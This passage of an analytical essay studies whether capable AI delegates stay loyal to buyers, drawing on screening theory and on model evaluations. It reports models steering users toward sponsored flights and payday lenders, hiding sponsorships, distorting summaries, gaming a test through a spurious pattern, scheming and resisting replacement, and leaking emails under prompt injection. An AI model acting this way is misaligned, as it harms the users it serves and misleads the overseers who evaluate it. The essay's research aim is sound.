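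The paper reports that 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time. The choice required almost no skill, since the model was given both prices. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean measure of loyalty, but it can't show what a skilled delegate might divert in a harder negotiation.

Wu and colleagues found that capability had no consistent effect on loyalty. In the Claude and Gemini families, larger and newer models were much more likely to put the user first, and GPT improved slightly. In the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, larger and newer models were less likely to do so. The study did not measure capability separately, and many of its comparisons mix a model's size with its generation.

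The effect of reasoning before answering depended on whether the user was likely to be well off, which the model could infer from their occupation and circumstances. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of wealthy users and 49% of poorer ones. Reasoning raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for wealthy users and lowered it by 9 points for poorer ones, though the average drop could be due to chance. If reasoning counts as a form of capability, it made models less loyal to wealthy users and perhaps more loyal to poorer ones.

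With reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended the sponsored flight to 62% of poorer users, and the more capable Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 8%. The same conversion to *r* gives +0.57. For wealthy users, the rates were 78% and 65%, which gives only +0.14. The first estimate is uncertain because Wu and colleagues report Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer users as 27%, 0% or 8% in different places, which implies values of *r* from +0.35 to +0.67.

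### Loyalty depends on the test

Wu and colleagues ran three other tests. In one, the user asked to book an unsponsored flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and whether it disclosed the sponsorship. In another, the user asked for help with a maths problem while a study service was a sponsor. In the last, a user in financial trouble asked for advice while the sponsors were payday lenders, whose short-term, high-cost loans can trap borrowers in debt.

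| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after raising a sponsored flight | Promoted a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

The four models rank in a different order in each column. Claude 4.5 Opus was the most loyal in its flight recommendations and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it nearly always hid the sponsorship. Grok recommended the sponsored flight most often and was the most open about sponsorship. GPT-5.1 never promoted the study service but usually suggested the payday lender. The correlation between competence and loyalty therefore depends on which kind of disloyalty the buyer cares about.

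The size of the sponsor's payment had little effect on the models' recommendations. Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, and found that most models responded more consistently to wealth. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated this test on GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. In the running example, side income influences the vendor, which decides what instructions to give the model. These results suggest that a model may follow those instructions however much the vendor earns from them.

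### How well the sponsorship results hold up

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated all four tests on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. All ten open-weight models did so more often for wealthy users. The basic effect therefore extends beyond the models that Wu and colleagues tested.

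The exact rates are less reliable. An AI model again judged the responses, and the sponsored rate for the same responses was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model judged them. An early version of the replication reported a rate of 4.7% because the judge ran out of space before giving its answer. The gaps between models in these studies are often smaller than the changes such details can cause.

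The more capable of the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o, was also more loyal than GPT-3.5 in two tests but less loyal in a third. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials and GPT-3.5 in 61%. GPT-4o promoted a study service in 4% of trials and GPT-3.5 in 58%. But when the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight, GPT-4o brought up a sponsored one in 79% of trials and GPT-3.5 in 11%. This last gap is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 brought up a sponsored flight in 73% to 86% of trials.

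The short user instruction mentioned earlier was the best of four that the replication tested. It asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, with rates of 20% and 16.5% respectively. For GPT-4o, the table instruction also worked better than changing the website's own instructions to tell the model to act only in the customer's interests, which lowered its rate from 45% to 26%.

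With the table, almost every model was loyal on this task, so there was little variation in loyalty that capability could explain. But the models were given both flights in advance. An agent that searches for its own options could leave the cheapest one out of the table without the buyer noticing. The replication also did not test this remedy on payday lenders, which the open-weight models promoted in 96% of trials and the OpenAI models promoted in all 200.

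### Agents that infer a user's wealth

An agent can also steer its user without a sponsor. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the emails or personal profiles of 32 invented users. Each user made the same kind of request, such as a flight to Chicago for a meeting, and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. They then compared the average price of the options recommended to wealthy and poorer users.

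| Models, from weakest to strongest or newest | Extra price of flights recommended to wealthy users |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | $13, $74, $107, $92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | $141, $176, $198 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-35B | $14, $138, $141 |

The gap between the prices recommended to wealthy and poorer users generally grew with capability, although it was smaller for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5. The pattern was less regular for health insurance, where the gap was $195 a month for the middle Qwen model and $133 for the largest. For flights, access to personal information raised the prices recommended to wealthy users by $85 on average and lowered those recommended to poorer users by $51. Blocking access to financial information removed most of the gap.

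A model can show a small gap between users because it lacks the skill to tell them apart, rather than because it is loyal. Qwen3.5-2B may be an example, since it looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, found the information but didn't use it. A buyer who saw only the recommendations could not distinguish these two cases and would overestimate the loyalty of weak models.

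A large price gap doesn't always show disloyalty either, because a wealthy traveller may prefer a more comfortable seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone doesn't show whether users are worse off. The clearest evidence comes from users who asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy users in this group and $128 to the poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had the largest gap when users stated no preference, but one of the smaller ones when they asked for the cheapest flight. Its capability may have helped it follow instructions in the second case, which is the better measure of loyalty.

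### Summaries that change what a document says

Buyers may also rely on a delegate to report what a contract or a supplier's offer says. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models summarise a document accurately when they disagree with it. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one version and contradicted them in the other. A model's *faithfulness gap* is the difference between the share of agreeing documents and the share of contradicting documents that it reported faithfully.

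Every model had a gap, and larger models usually had larger ones. The gap was 7.2 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points, and faithfully reported about two thirds of the documents it disagreed with. When the larger Llama model reasoned first, its gap rose to 40.7 points.

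Much of this apparent fall in loyalty with capability comes from training. Zahraei and colleagues compared versions of the same models at different stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate example answers. In a later stage, *direct preference optimisation*, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

| Model | Faithfulness gap after imitation | Faithfulness gap after preference training |
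|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu-3, 70 billion parameters | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |

Before preference training, the larger model was two points more faithful than the smaller one, a difference that could be chance. After training, it was less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference training penalises models for repeating harmful or false claims, and that the models generalise this to other material. Larger models also have firmer beliefs and detect disagreements more reliably. A developer's choice of training can therefore create a negative correlation between size and faithfulness.

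Preference training also made the changes harder to notice. Before it, 6% of the larger Tulu-3 model's summaries of safety-related documents reported the opposite of the source without any warning, and after it, 47% did. A buyer would have no reason to check such a summary.

The connection with loyalty is loose, however, because nobody pays the model to change the document, and the change may come from training meant to protect people from false health advice or prejudice. Models showed little or no gap on political and other subjective topics, where they hold no firm beliefs. A scanner lease contains few claims that conflict with a model's beliefs, so this kind of unfaithfulness would rarely affect the dental practice.

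### Which delegates reach the market

Even perfect tests of the delegates on sale could mislead us about how competence and loyalty are related. Suppose the two traits are independent among all the delegates that vendors develop, and each of the four types makes up a quarter. Suppose also that vendors never sell unskilled-disloyal delegates, because they fail often and audits catch many of them. Each of the other three types then makes up a third of the delegates on sale.

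Two thirds of these delegates are skilled, two thirds are loyal and one third are both. Scoring each trait as 1 or 0, as before, gives

- covariance: 1/3 − (2/3 × 2/3) = −1/9;
- variance of each trait: 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9;
- correlation: (−1/9) / (2/9) = −0.5.

Skill and loyalty are clearly negatively correlated among the delegates on the market, although skill has no effect on loyalty. Unskilled delegates reach the market only if they are loyal, so all the unskilled delegates on sale are loyal, compared with half of the skilled ones. If only half of the unskilled, disloyal delegates are kept off the market, the correlation is −0.17.

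More generally, if the correlation before this selection is *r*, removing all the unskilled-disloyal delegates changes it to −(1 − *r*)/2, so even a correlation of +0.6 becomes −0.2. Other kinds of selection can have the opposite effect. If scandals drove out all the skilled-disloyal delegates instead, two independent traits would have a correlation of +0.5 among the remaining delegates.

Removing the unskilled, disloyal delegates doesn't change the skilled ones, so half of them are still loyal. A buyer who looks only at skilled delegates can easily get this wrong by putting the new correlation, −0.5, into the earlier formula for their loyal share, (1 + *r*)/2. The result, one in four, is wrong because the formula assumes that half of all delegates have each trait, which is no longer true after the removal. The buyer needs to estimate the loyal share of skilled delegates directly.

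Similar selection could affect the studies of AI models. Developers may not release models that perform poorly on both capability and safety tests, and researchers mostly study models that are available. Researchers can also select by competence when they analyse their results. Priyanshu and colleagues left out trials in which a model invented options that weren't on the list, and dropped 5 of their 39 combinations of model and type of purchase because fewer than half the trials were usable. They warn that the usable trials from such models may not be typical.

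### Can a buyer rely on the correlation?

The evidence doesn't support treating *r* as always positive or always negative. Xu and colleagues found that, under inducement, the stronger of two related models was more often the more honest one, but the largest difference in coding favoured the weaker model. In the sponsorship tests, loyalty rose with capability in some model families and fell in others. More capable models also tended to respond more to a user's wealth and to change more of what they summarised, although neither behaviour is clearly disloyal in the sense that matters to a buyer.

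The correlation between capability and loyalty is probably far from perfect in either direction. Most of the comparisons that can be converted to *r* give values between −0.4 and +0.4, with one uncertain estimate near +0.6. These are correlations between pairs of models on particular tests, not across the market, where the value would also depend on which vendors accept commissions. But if the true value is in this range, a buyer should expect to meet all four types of delegate.

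The greatest problem is that the correlation between capability and loyalty is unstable. It changed sign between tool use and coding, between one form of disloyalty and another, and possibly between stages of training. New model versions also arrive quickly. The three studies that tested Claude Opus appeared within about six months of one another, and each used a different version.

A buyer should therefore not treat a delegate's skill as evidence for or against its loyalty. Some decisions don't depend on the exact correlation. In the earlier example, where half of all delegates were loyal, screening was the best option at any *r* between −0.8 and +0.4, which covers most of the values above. For other decisions, evidence about the particular delegate is more useful than an average across models if it comes from the same kind of task and includes a realistic temptation.

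## Do AI vendors and models respond to menus as the theory assumes?

In screening theory, the same party knows its type, chooses the contract, does the work and pays any penalty. A plumber who signs a guarantee against inflated bills knows whether he inflates them. With an AI delegate, the model does the work, but the vendor chooses the contract and pays if a job fails or an audit reports a breach. A menu can therefore reveal only what the vendor knows or believes about the model.

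### What the vendor knows about its delegate

Some disloyalty is the vendor's own decision. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues list several ways a vendor might put itself first, such as favouring commercial partners over the user's best option or secretly giving lower-paying users less computing power. A vendor that has agreed a commission with a scanner lessor knows what its delegate will do, so the earlier results on menus apply to it unchanged.

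Vendors may not know about other kinds of disloyalty. A delegate might have learned in training to favour certain brands, including the lessor's, without anyone intending it. Suppose vendors know how skilled their delegates are but not whether they are loyal, so they estimate loyalty from the market as a whole. If the traits are uncorrelated, every skilled vendor expects to pay 18, the average of 9 and 27, under guarantees of 100 and 200, so all of them accept a premium of 18 and none accepts less. The menu still separates skilled vendors from unskilled ones, but it pools the loyal and the disloyal.

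The correlation *r* now affects vendors' choices, because a vendor that is unsure whether its delegate is loyal can use the delegate's skill as evidence. When each vendor knew its own type, *r* had no effect on these choices.

| *r* | Payments a skilled vendor expects | Payments an unskilled vendor expects |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 23.4 | 38.2 |
| 0 | 18 | 59.5 |
| +0.6 | 12.6 | 80.8 |

A positive correlation makes the guaranteed contract cheaper for the buyer, because skilled vendors are more confident that they won't have to pay. But the menu doesn't separate loyal vendors from disloyal ones at any value of *r*.

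The menu may also give vendors a reason to test whether their delegates are loyal. Suppose the traits are uncorrelated, the premium is 18, and a skilled vendor can test its delegate before choosing a contract. If the delegate is loyal, the vendor takes the guaranteed contract and gains 9 per job. If not, it keeps the plain contract. Testing is therefore worth 4.5 per job on average, while signing the guaranteed contract without a test gains nothing on average. A vendor expecting 10,000 jobs would pay up to 45,000 for a reliable test, and once vendors have tested their delegates, the menu again separates those with loyal delegates from those with disloyal ones. The premium has to be moderate, because at 27 a vendor could sign without testing and break even if its delegate turned out to be disloyal. The test also has to work on models that may recognise they are being tested.

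### Disloyalty from a layer the vendor does not control

Several companies shape a delegate's behaviour. Cheong and colleagues point to the developer that trains the model, the host that runs it, the developer that builds the agent around it and the providers of its tools. The user has no contract with most of them. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call such parties "shadow principals" when an agent serves their interests alongside the user's. They warn that users may not notice this influence and may believe they alone control the agent.

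Suppose a lease-comparison tool takes a commission from a lessor and ranks that lessor's scanners first, and the delegate's vendor receives none of the commission. If the vendor knows about the commission, screening is easier than in the running example. At a price of 29 with guarantees of 100 and 200, the skilled-disloyal vendor would lose 18 without its side income, instead of making 22. It would therefore refuse the contract, and the buyer wouldn't need a conduct guarantee above 475 to keep it out. The vendor could also switch to an honest tool, which would reduce its expected payments from 27 to 9.

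If the vendor doesn't know about the commission, the menu again pools loyal and disloyal delegates. If every vendor uses the same tool, or the same flawed model, the menu can't separate them, even if they all know about the flaw. The guarantee can still compensate the buyer, but many claims would come at once. A vendor with 1,000 jobs would expect to pay 20,000 for reported breaches instead of 4,000.

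A vendor could ask the tool provider for a guarantee of its own. The provider, which knows about the commission, would then choose the contract, but the guarantee can't bind outsiders who have no contract with anyone in the chain. For example, a lessor could hide an instruction in its offer for the delegate to read, which is called prompt injection. Cheong and colleagues explain that agents are vulnerable because they process everything they read in the same way and can't reliably verify who their user is. They cite Shapira and colleagues, who documented agents disclosing 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after a stranger presented the request as urgent.

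These agents served someone else although neither they nor their vendors gained from it. Resisting manipulation is partly a skill, so this kind of disloyalty might become rarer as agents become more competent, which would raise *r*. That might not happen if attackers improve just as quickly.

### Honest agents who would lie to get a contract

The theory so far assumes that loyal and disloyal vendors both choose whichever contract pays more. Some economists have asked whether a menu can instead make use of people's honesty. *Screening ethics when honest agents keep their word* (Alger and Renault, 2006) cites a study of a firm that let its employees believe it had relaxed its monitoring while secretly continuing to monitor them closely. Only some of the employees began to shirk more.

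In Alger and Renault's model, an employer hires an agent who may be a good or bad match for the task. The agent knows from the start whether they are honest but learns about the match only after signing. A dishonest agent reports whatever pays best, while an honest agent reports the match truthfully once they have signed a contract that specifies what happens in each case. Before signing, however, even an honest agent will lie about being honest to get a better contract.

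In this illustrative example, each unit of output is worth 12 to the employer. Producing *x* units costs the agent *x*² in a bad match and *x*²/2 in a good one. Two thirds of matches are good, and two thirds of agents are honest. An employer who could see the match would ask for 6 units in a bad match and 12 in a good one, and pay exactly the agent's cost.

Offering that contract to everyone works well with honest agents, but dishonest ones always claim the match is bad. When the match is actually good, they receive 36 for work that costs them 18. The employer earns 52 on average. The employer could instead treat everyone as dishonest and reduce output in a bad match to 3 units, which makes lying less profitable. Every agent with a good match then keeps a rent of 4.5, and the employer earns 54.

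A menu that screens for honesty earns slightly more, about 54.7:

| Contract | If the agent reports a bad match | If the agent reports a good match |
|---|---|---|
| For honest agents | Produce 4 units for 16 | Produce 12 units for 74 |
| For dishonest agents | Produce 12 units for 80 | Produce 2 units for 4 |

The contract for dishonest agents asks for more output after a report of a bad match, because the employer expects these agents to lie every time and takes each report to mean the opposite. A dishonest agent with a good match reports a bad one and makes 80 − 72 = 8. If that agent took the contract for honest agents, it could claim a bad match and make 16 − 8 = 8, so it has no reason to switch. An honest agent with a good match has no reason to switch either, because it would have to report the match truthfully and would make 4 − 2 = 2, the same as under its own contract.

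This menu lowers the honest agent's rent in a good match from 4.5 to 2 but can't remove it, because honest agents would then pose as dishonest ones. Alger and Renault find that screening for honesty is worthwhile only if most agents are honest and good matches are likely enough. Otherwise, the employer should either treat everyone as dishonest or, if dishonesty is rare enough, offer the trusting contract and accept some lies. They admit that a contract requiring more output in a worse match is "a bit unsettling", since an honest person may not feel bound by such a promise.

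### Honest agents who mind that others lie

An honest person may also stop telling the truth if a contract rewards liars. In *Screening Ethics when Honest Agents Care about Fairness*, Alger and Renault (2006) assume that honest agents report truthfully only if they don't expect too many others to lie.

Full screening would give dishonest agents enough rent to get them to reveal the match, and give honest agents none. An employer could achieve this if honest agents always told the truth, but Alger and Renault find that even the slightest intolerance for lying makes it impossible.

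The menu above shows the difficulty. It offers two terms to agents who report a bad match: 4 units for a payment of 16, or 12 units for 80. An agent whose match was actually bad would break even on the smaller job and lose 64 on the larger one, so only a liar would choose the larger one. An employer that wants to pay dishonest agents more than honest ones with the same match needs a term that agents can get only by lying. An honest agent who minds lying can see what the term is for, and may then start lying too.

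Partial screening for honesty can still be possible if there are more than two possible matches. An earlier version of *Screening Ethics when Honest Agents Care about Fairness* concludes that the employer can't screen for honesty at all when matches are only good or bad. If agents strongly dislike lying by others, the employer does best to treat everyone as dishonest.

### Is an instruction-following model an honest agent?

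A model trained to follow instructions is more like the agent who keeps their word than the one who cares about fairness, and an instruction given in advance serves as the promise. The vendor may say whatever wins the contract. Together, the model and vendor closely resemble Alger and Renault's honest type, which is opportunistic before signing and truthful afterwards. For example, a truthful delegate that finds the scanner lease needs far less computing than expected will tell the dental practice if its instructions require it to, even though its vendor could have charged for a harder job.

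The comparison with a person who keeps promises fails if the vendor can change the model's instructions. An obedient model might then report every job as hard, which such a person would refuse to do. A buyer also can't assume that a model will stay truthful after the contract is signed, since pressure and temptation made every model in Xu and colleagues' tests deceive more often. Those tests did not examine whether a model becomes less truthful when it learns that others are rewarded for lying, as the fairness-minded agent does.

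### Do models act on payoffs?

A vendor could try to pass a guarantee on to its delegate by stating in the instructions that a breach costs 200. Whether this works depends on how the model treats a stated payoff. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a game in which one agent can protect another at its own expense.

Each agent has a case with a hidden unsafe option that only its partner can discover. An agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35. Alternatively, it can give up that reward and pay a cost *k* to check its partner's case and send a warning. In one version, scripted partners ensured that the team succeeded only if the tested model checked. Team success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. Checking therefore paid off for the model only if

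α > 0.35 + *k*.

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the model needed a share above 0.45. With a share of 0.40, it would lose 0.05 by checking, although the team as a whole would gain. Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions per model. Three models closely followed the predicted boundary:

| Model | Checked when it would lose 0.05 | Checked at the boundary | Checked when it would gain 0.05 |
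|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Claude Fable 5, by contrast, checked in 97.9% of all decisions where checking would lower its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. It sometimes gave protecting the other agent as its reason for accepting the loss. Opus 4.8 checked in 46.3% of such decisions, mostly further from the boundary, so it tended to help more broadly than its close fit in the table suggests.

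Fable's helpfulness did not carry over to the full game, in which models played every role. There, Fable checked 56% of the time when checking was free and 6% of the time at a cost of 0.15. Sol still checked 99% of the time at that cost. A buyer therefore couldn't use Fable's behavior in one version of the game to predict how it would respond to an incentive in the other.

Malenfant's models had no menu to choose from, and their payoffs were numbers in a prompt. The results show that some models will act as if they wanted a payoff assigned to them. A vendor might influence Sol by stating a penalty in its instructions. A model that ignores stated payoffs might respond little to the same penalty, but it might also be harder to tempt with a stated commission. This last possibility fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the size of a commission barely changed most models' recommendations.

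Motivational wording alone may achieve little. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports 240 trials with two models and 60 office-assistant tasks with verifiable results. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62), but a policy that changed the agents' resources, such as the model or the amount of computing, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100% (*p* = 0.008).

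Su treats this as support for rewarding agents with resources. Su counts an incentive as real only if the principal can set it, it depends on verified results, and it changes what the agent can do. But the extra resources may have made the agents more capable, so the result doesn't show that they worked harder to earn more resources later.

The improvement was also expensive. The resource policy cost 4.8 times as much but raised success by a factor of only 1.67, so each success cost almost three times as much as before. Su's model predicts that such a policy can pay for itself only when success starts below 21%, because from any higher rate, even perfect success would be less than a 4.8-fold increase.

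### Vendors can change the model instead

A vendor can rewrite its delegate's instructions or retrain the model until the delegate scores well under the contract, without having to persuade it. Malenfant tried rewriting the instructions with GEPA, a program that repeatedly revises them to raise a model's score. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of decisions in which the model checked its partner's case fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

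The new instructions relied on a pattern in the training examples. The unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so the model could avoid it without checking. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when it was reversed.

An outcome guarantee gives a vendor a similar reason to optimise for whatever the contract can verify. The vendor's delegate might learn to avoid verifiable failures without finding better leases. The vendor would be responding to the guarantee as the theory assumes, but a lower failure rate would no longer be good evidence of skill, and it would not show the buyer how the delegate behaves when conditions change.

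### Paying for results instead of tokens

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) describes payment per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) as the current standard for access to models. This pricing rewards padded answers and the secret use of cheaper models. It also does not by itself separate loyal vendors from disloyal ones, because the payment does not depend on failures or audit results.

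Sreenivas and Larson instead pay an agent a share α of the value of its results. The agent secretly chooses a model and the number of tokens to spend on each question. If *x* is the number of useful tokens, accuracy is

*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − e^(−*κx*)),

where *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach and *κ* is how quickly it gets there. With a cost of *c* per token, the agent earns α*q*(*x*) − *cx*, so its best number of useful tokens is

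*x* = (1/*κ*) ln(α*Mκ*/*c*).

They fitted this curve to models answering mathematics questions. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a share of one half would lead the agent to use about 480 tokens, on top of an initial 177 that produce no correct answers. At low shares, the agent does better with a cheaper model with 1 billion parameters. In theory, it switches to the larger model when its share reaches 0.367.

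A learning algorithm that tried different choices and tracked its rewards switched at 0.409 after 2,000 rounds. It was built to maximise its reward, so this mainly confirms that such an agent can find the predicted answer by trial and error.

Sreenivas and Larson also had three language models make the same choices, told them to maximise profit and showed them their last 20 decisions. All three responded in the right direction, choosing the larger Llama model more often as the share rose. But even with this explicit goal, two of them chose it too often at low shares, and all three spent fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

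A menu can still work despite such errors. Suppose vendors misjudge their expected payments by up to 20% in either direction. Under guarantees of 100 and 200, the skilled-loyal vendor would expect to pay at most 10.8 and every other type at least 19.2, so a premium of 15 would still separate them. The menu can tolerate errors of up to about 45%, whereas an outcome guarantee of 100 alone can separate the two skilled types only if errors stay below about 17%.

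### Do principal-agent models fit AI?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economic theory applies even when one AI model delegates to another, because the models have hidden information and conflicting goals. A supervising model can't see everything its subordinates have read or computed, and checking it all would defeat the purpose of delegating. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite experiments where models deceived people or resisted replacement.

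They also describe two kinds of *scheming*, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, in economic terms. A model that hides its aims until people trust it with more authority is a case of adverse selection, while one that already acts against its principal in secret is a case of moral hazard. A menu remedies adverse selection only if the party with the hidden aim chooses the contract.

Rauba and colleagues concede that a contract is ill-defined for a language model, and suggest treating the model's public release as the moment of signing. This helps distinguish what a model hides before release from what it does afterwards, but it does not give the model a set of contracts to choose from or a reason to prefer one.

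The theory assumes that agents consistently maximise something, and critics may object that language models don't. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption may suit AI better than it suits people, because developers train models to optimise objectives. But success at a training objective doesn't make a model value the payments in a later contract. Sol and Fable both understood Malenfant's payoffs, but only Sol consistently acted on them.

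Cheong and colleagues argue against treating AI agents like human ones. An AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so liability can't deter it. The law's model of one principal and one agent also doesn't fit when several companies shape the agent's behaviour, and it becomes hard to prove which one caused a breach.

These objections are strongest against a menu offered to the model itself. A vendor has money and a reputation to lose, and it can choose between contracts in its own interest. The difficulty of proving who caused a breach matters less if the vendor has agreed to pay regardless of who caused it, because the buyer then needs to prove only that the breach occurred. The vendor has to recover the money from its suppliers. But even a loyal vendor will charge more for a promise that covers companies it can't observe.

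## What can a buyer do when no menu separates the types?

Menus fail when vendors can't pay large enough penalties, when audits miss too much, or when vendors don't know whether their delegates are loyal. A buyer who can see skill but not loyalty then has to treat all skilled delegates alike. The buyer can give them full authority, narrow their authority, test them before hiring, choose a less skilled delegate, or act alone.

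In the running example, acting alone is as good as hiring a delegate worth 70. Compared with acting alone, a skilled-loyal delegate therefore gains the buyer 30, and a skilled-disloyal one loses the buyer 10. If a share *q* = (1 + *r*)/2 of skilled delegates are loyal, hiring one with full authority gains

30*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 40*q* − 10

on average. This is positive when *r* is above −0.5.

### Limits on the delegate's authority

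If the dental practice has several leases to renew, it can give the delegate half of them, handle the rest itself and pay half the price. This halves both the gain from a loyal delegate and the loss from a disloyal one.

| *r* | Average gain over acting alone, full scope | Average gain over acting alone, half scope |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −2 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| +0.6 | 22 | 11 |

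The limit never changes whether hiring is better than acting alone. It halves the benefit when hiring is better, and when hiring is worse, acting alone still beats hiring with the limit. The same is true of any limit that keeps a share *k* of both the gain and the loss, because *k*(40*q* − 10) always has the same sign as 40*q* − 10. A risk-averse buyer might still prefer the smaller stakes.

Limiting a delegate's authority can be the best choice only if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. Suppose a practice gains 20 when a loyal delegate finds a cheap lessor and another 10 when that delegate negotiates the maintenance terms. With a disloyal delegate, it loses 2 in the search, which is easy to check, and 8 in the maintenance terms, which are not easy to check. If the practice negotiates those terms itself, its average gain from hiring is 20*q* − 2(1 − *q*). Hiring with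 this limit is better than acting alone when *r* is above −0.82, and better than giving the delegate full authority when *r* is below −0.11.

It therefore matters which decisions the buyer hands over, not just how many. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Under their assumptions, a person should be willing to hand an AI every possible decision only if learning the AI's beliefs and values would lead that person to share its preferences. But handing over one kind of decision can be worthwhile even if the AI's values are quite different from the person's.

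### Limiting what an AI can influence

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who controls what information an AI can use. The designer decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows from past data what share of patients need treatment, but not which ones. The designer chooses an extra attribute, such as a pattern in patients' heartbeats, and asks the AI how it relates to the need for treatment. The designer then treats every group in which, according to the AI, at least half of the patients need it.

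The AI is either aligned or misaligned. Both types know the truth, and the aligned type reports it. The designer already knows how many patients have the attribute and how many need treatment overall, so the misaligned type tells the most harmful lie that is consistent with those two numbers.

Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the designer is willing to mistreat at most 10%. The designer should reveal only an attribute that singles out 10% of patients. At best they all need treatment, and at worst none do. The AI can't persuade the designer to treat the other 90%, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be 45% of all patients, more than the 30% known to need it.

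This rule limits the loss to 10 per 100 patients, but also limits the gain to 10. Fudenberg and Liang find that if fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the best-case gain and the worst-case loss increase equally with the AI's influence. As with the half-scope limit, partial influence is never better than both full influence and none. A designer who weights the two cases by the probability of each type should give the AI full influence if it is more likely to be aligned than misaligned, and none if it is less likely.

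Partial trust can be best when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. An aligned AI might reveal that the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A misaligned AI could claim that two thirds of the larger group need it, which also comes to 40% of all patients. The designer would then treat 60% of patients, none of whom need it. If the attribute singles out just under 20% of patients, this lie no longer works, because the AI would have to claim that at least half of the remaining patients need treatment, and that would be more than 40% of all patients.

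| Share of patients the attribute singles out | Best case, per patient | Worst case, per patient | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (trust) | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% (hedge) | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None (distrust) | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

Hedging gives up 0.2 in the best case to save 0.4 in the worst, so it meets the condition for a useful limit.

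The designer can do even better by choosing how informative the attribute can be. If at most a third of patients need treatment, Fudenberg and Liang find that a designer with intermediate trust should use attributes that identify a small group who definitely need treatment and don't distinguish among the rest. With 30% in need and even odds of misalignment, their formulas give an attribute that singles out about 16% of patients. No value of the attribute rules out a need for treatment, so about 16% of the patients a misaligned AI picks still benefit. The designer gains 0.16 in the best case and loses 0.11 in the worst, so using the AI is beneficial on average.

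The misaligned AI in Fudenberg and Liang's model is more hostile than the skilled-disloyal delegate, who still gets the buyer a deal worth 60. They leave partial alignment to future work. Their designer also limits the harm without trying to find out which type the AI is.

### Tests that look like real work

A buyer could try to find out by testing the agent on tasks it can't distinguish from real ones. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives a simple example. An agent that handles a user's money gets 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals it. The user first runs the agent in a simulation and rejects it if it steals. Since the agent can't tell the simulation from reality, it has to steal with the same probability *p* in both. Its average payoff is

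(1 − *p*)² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* − 2*p*²,

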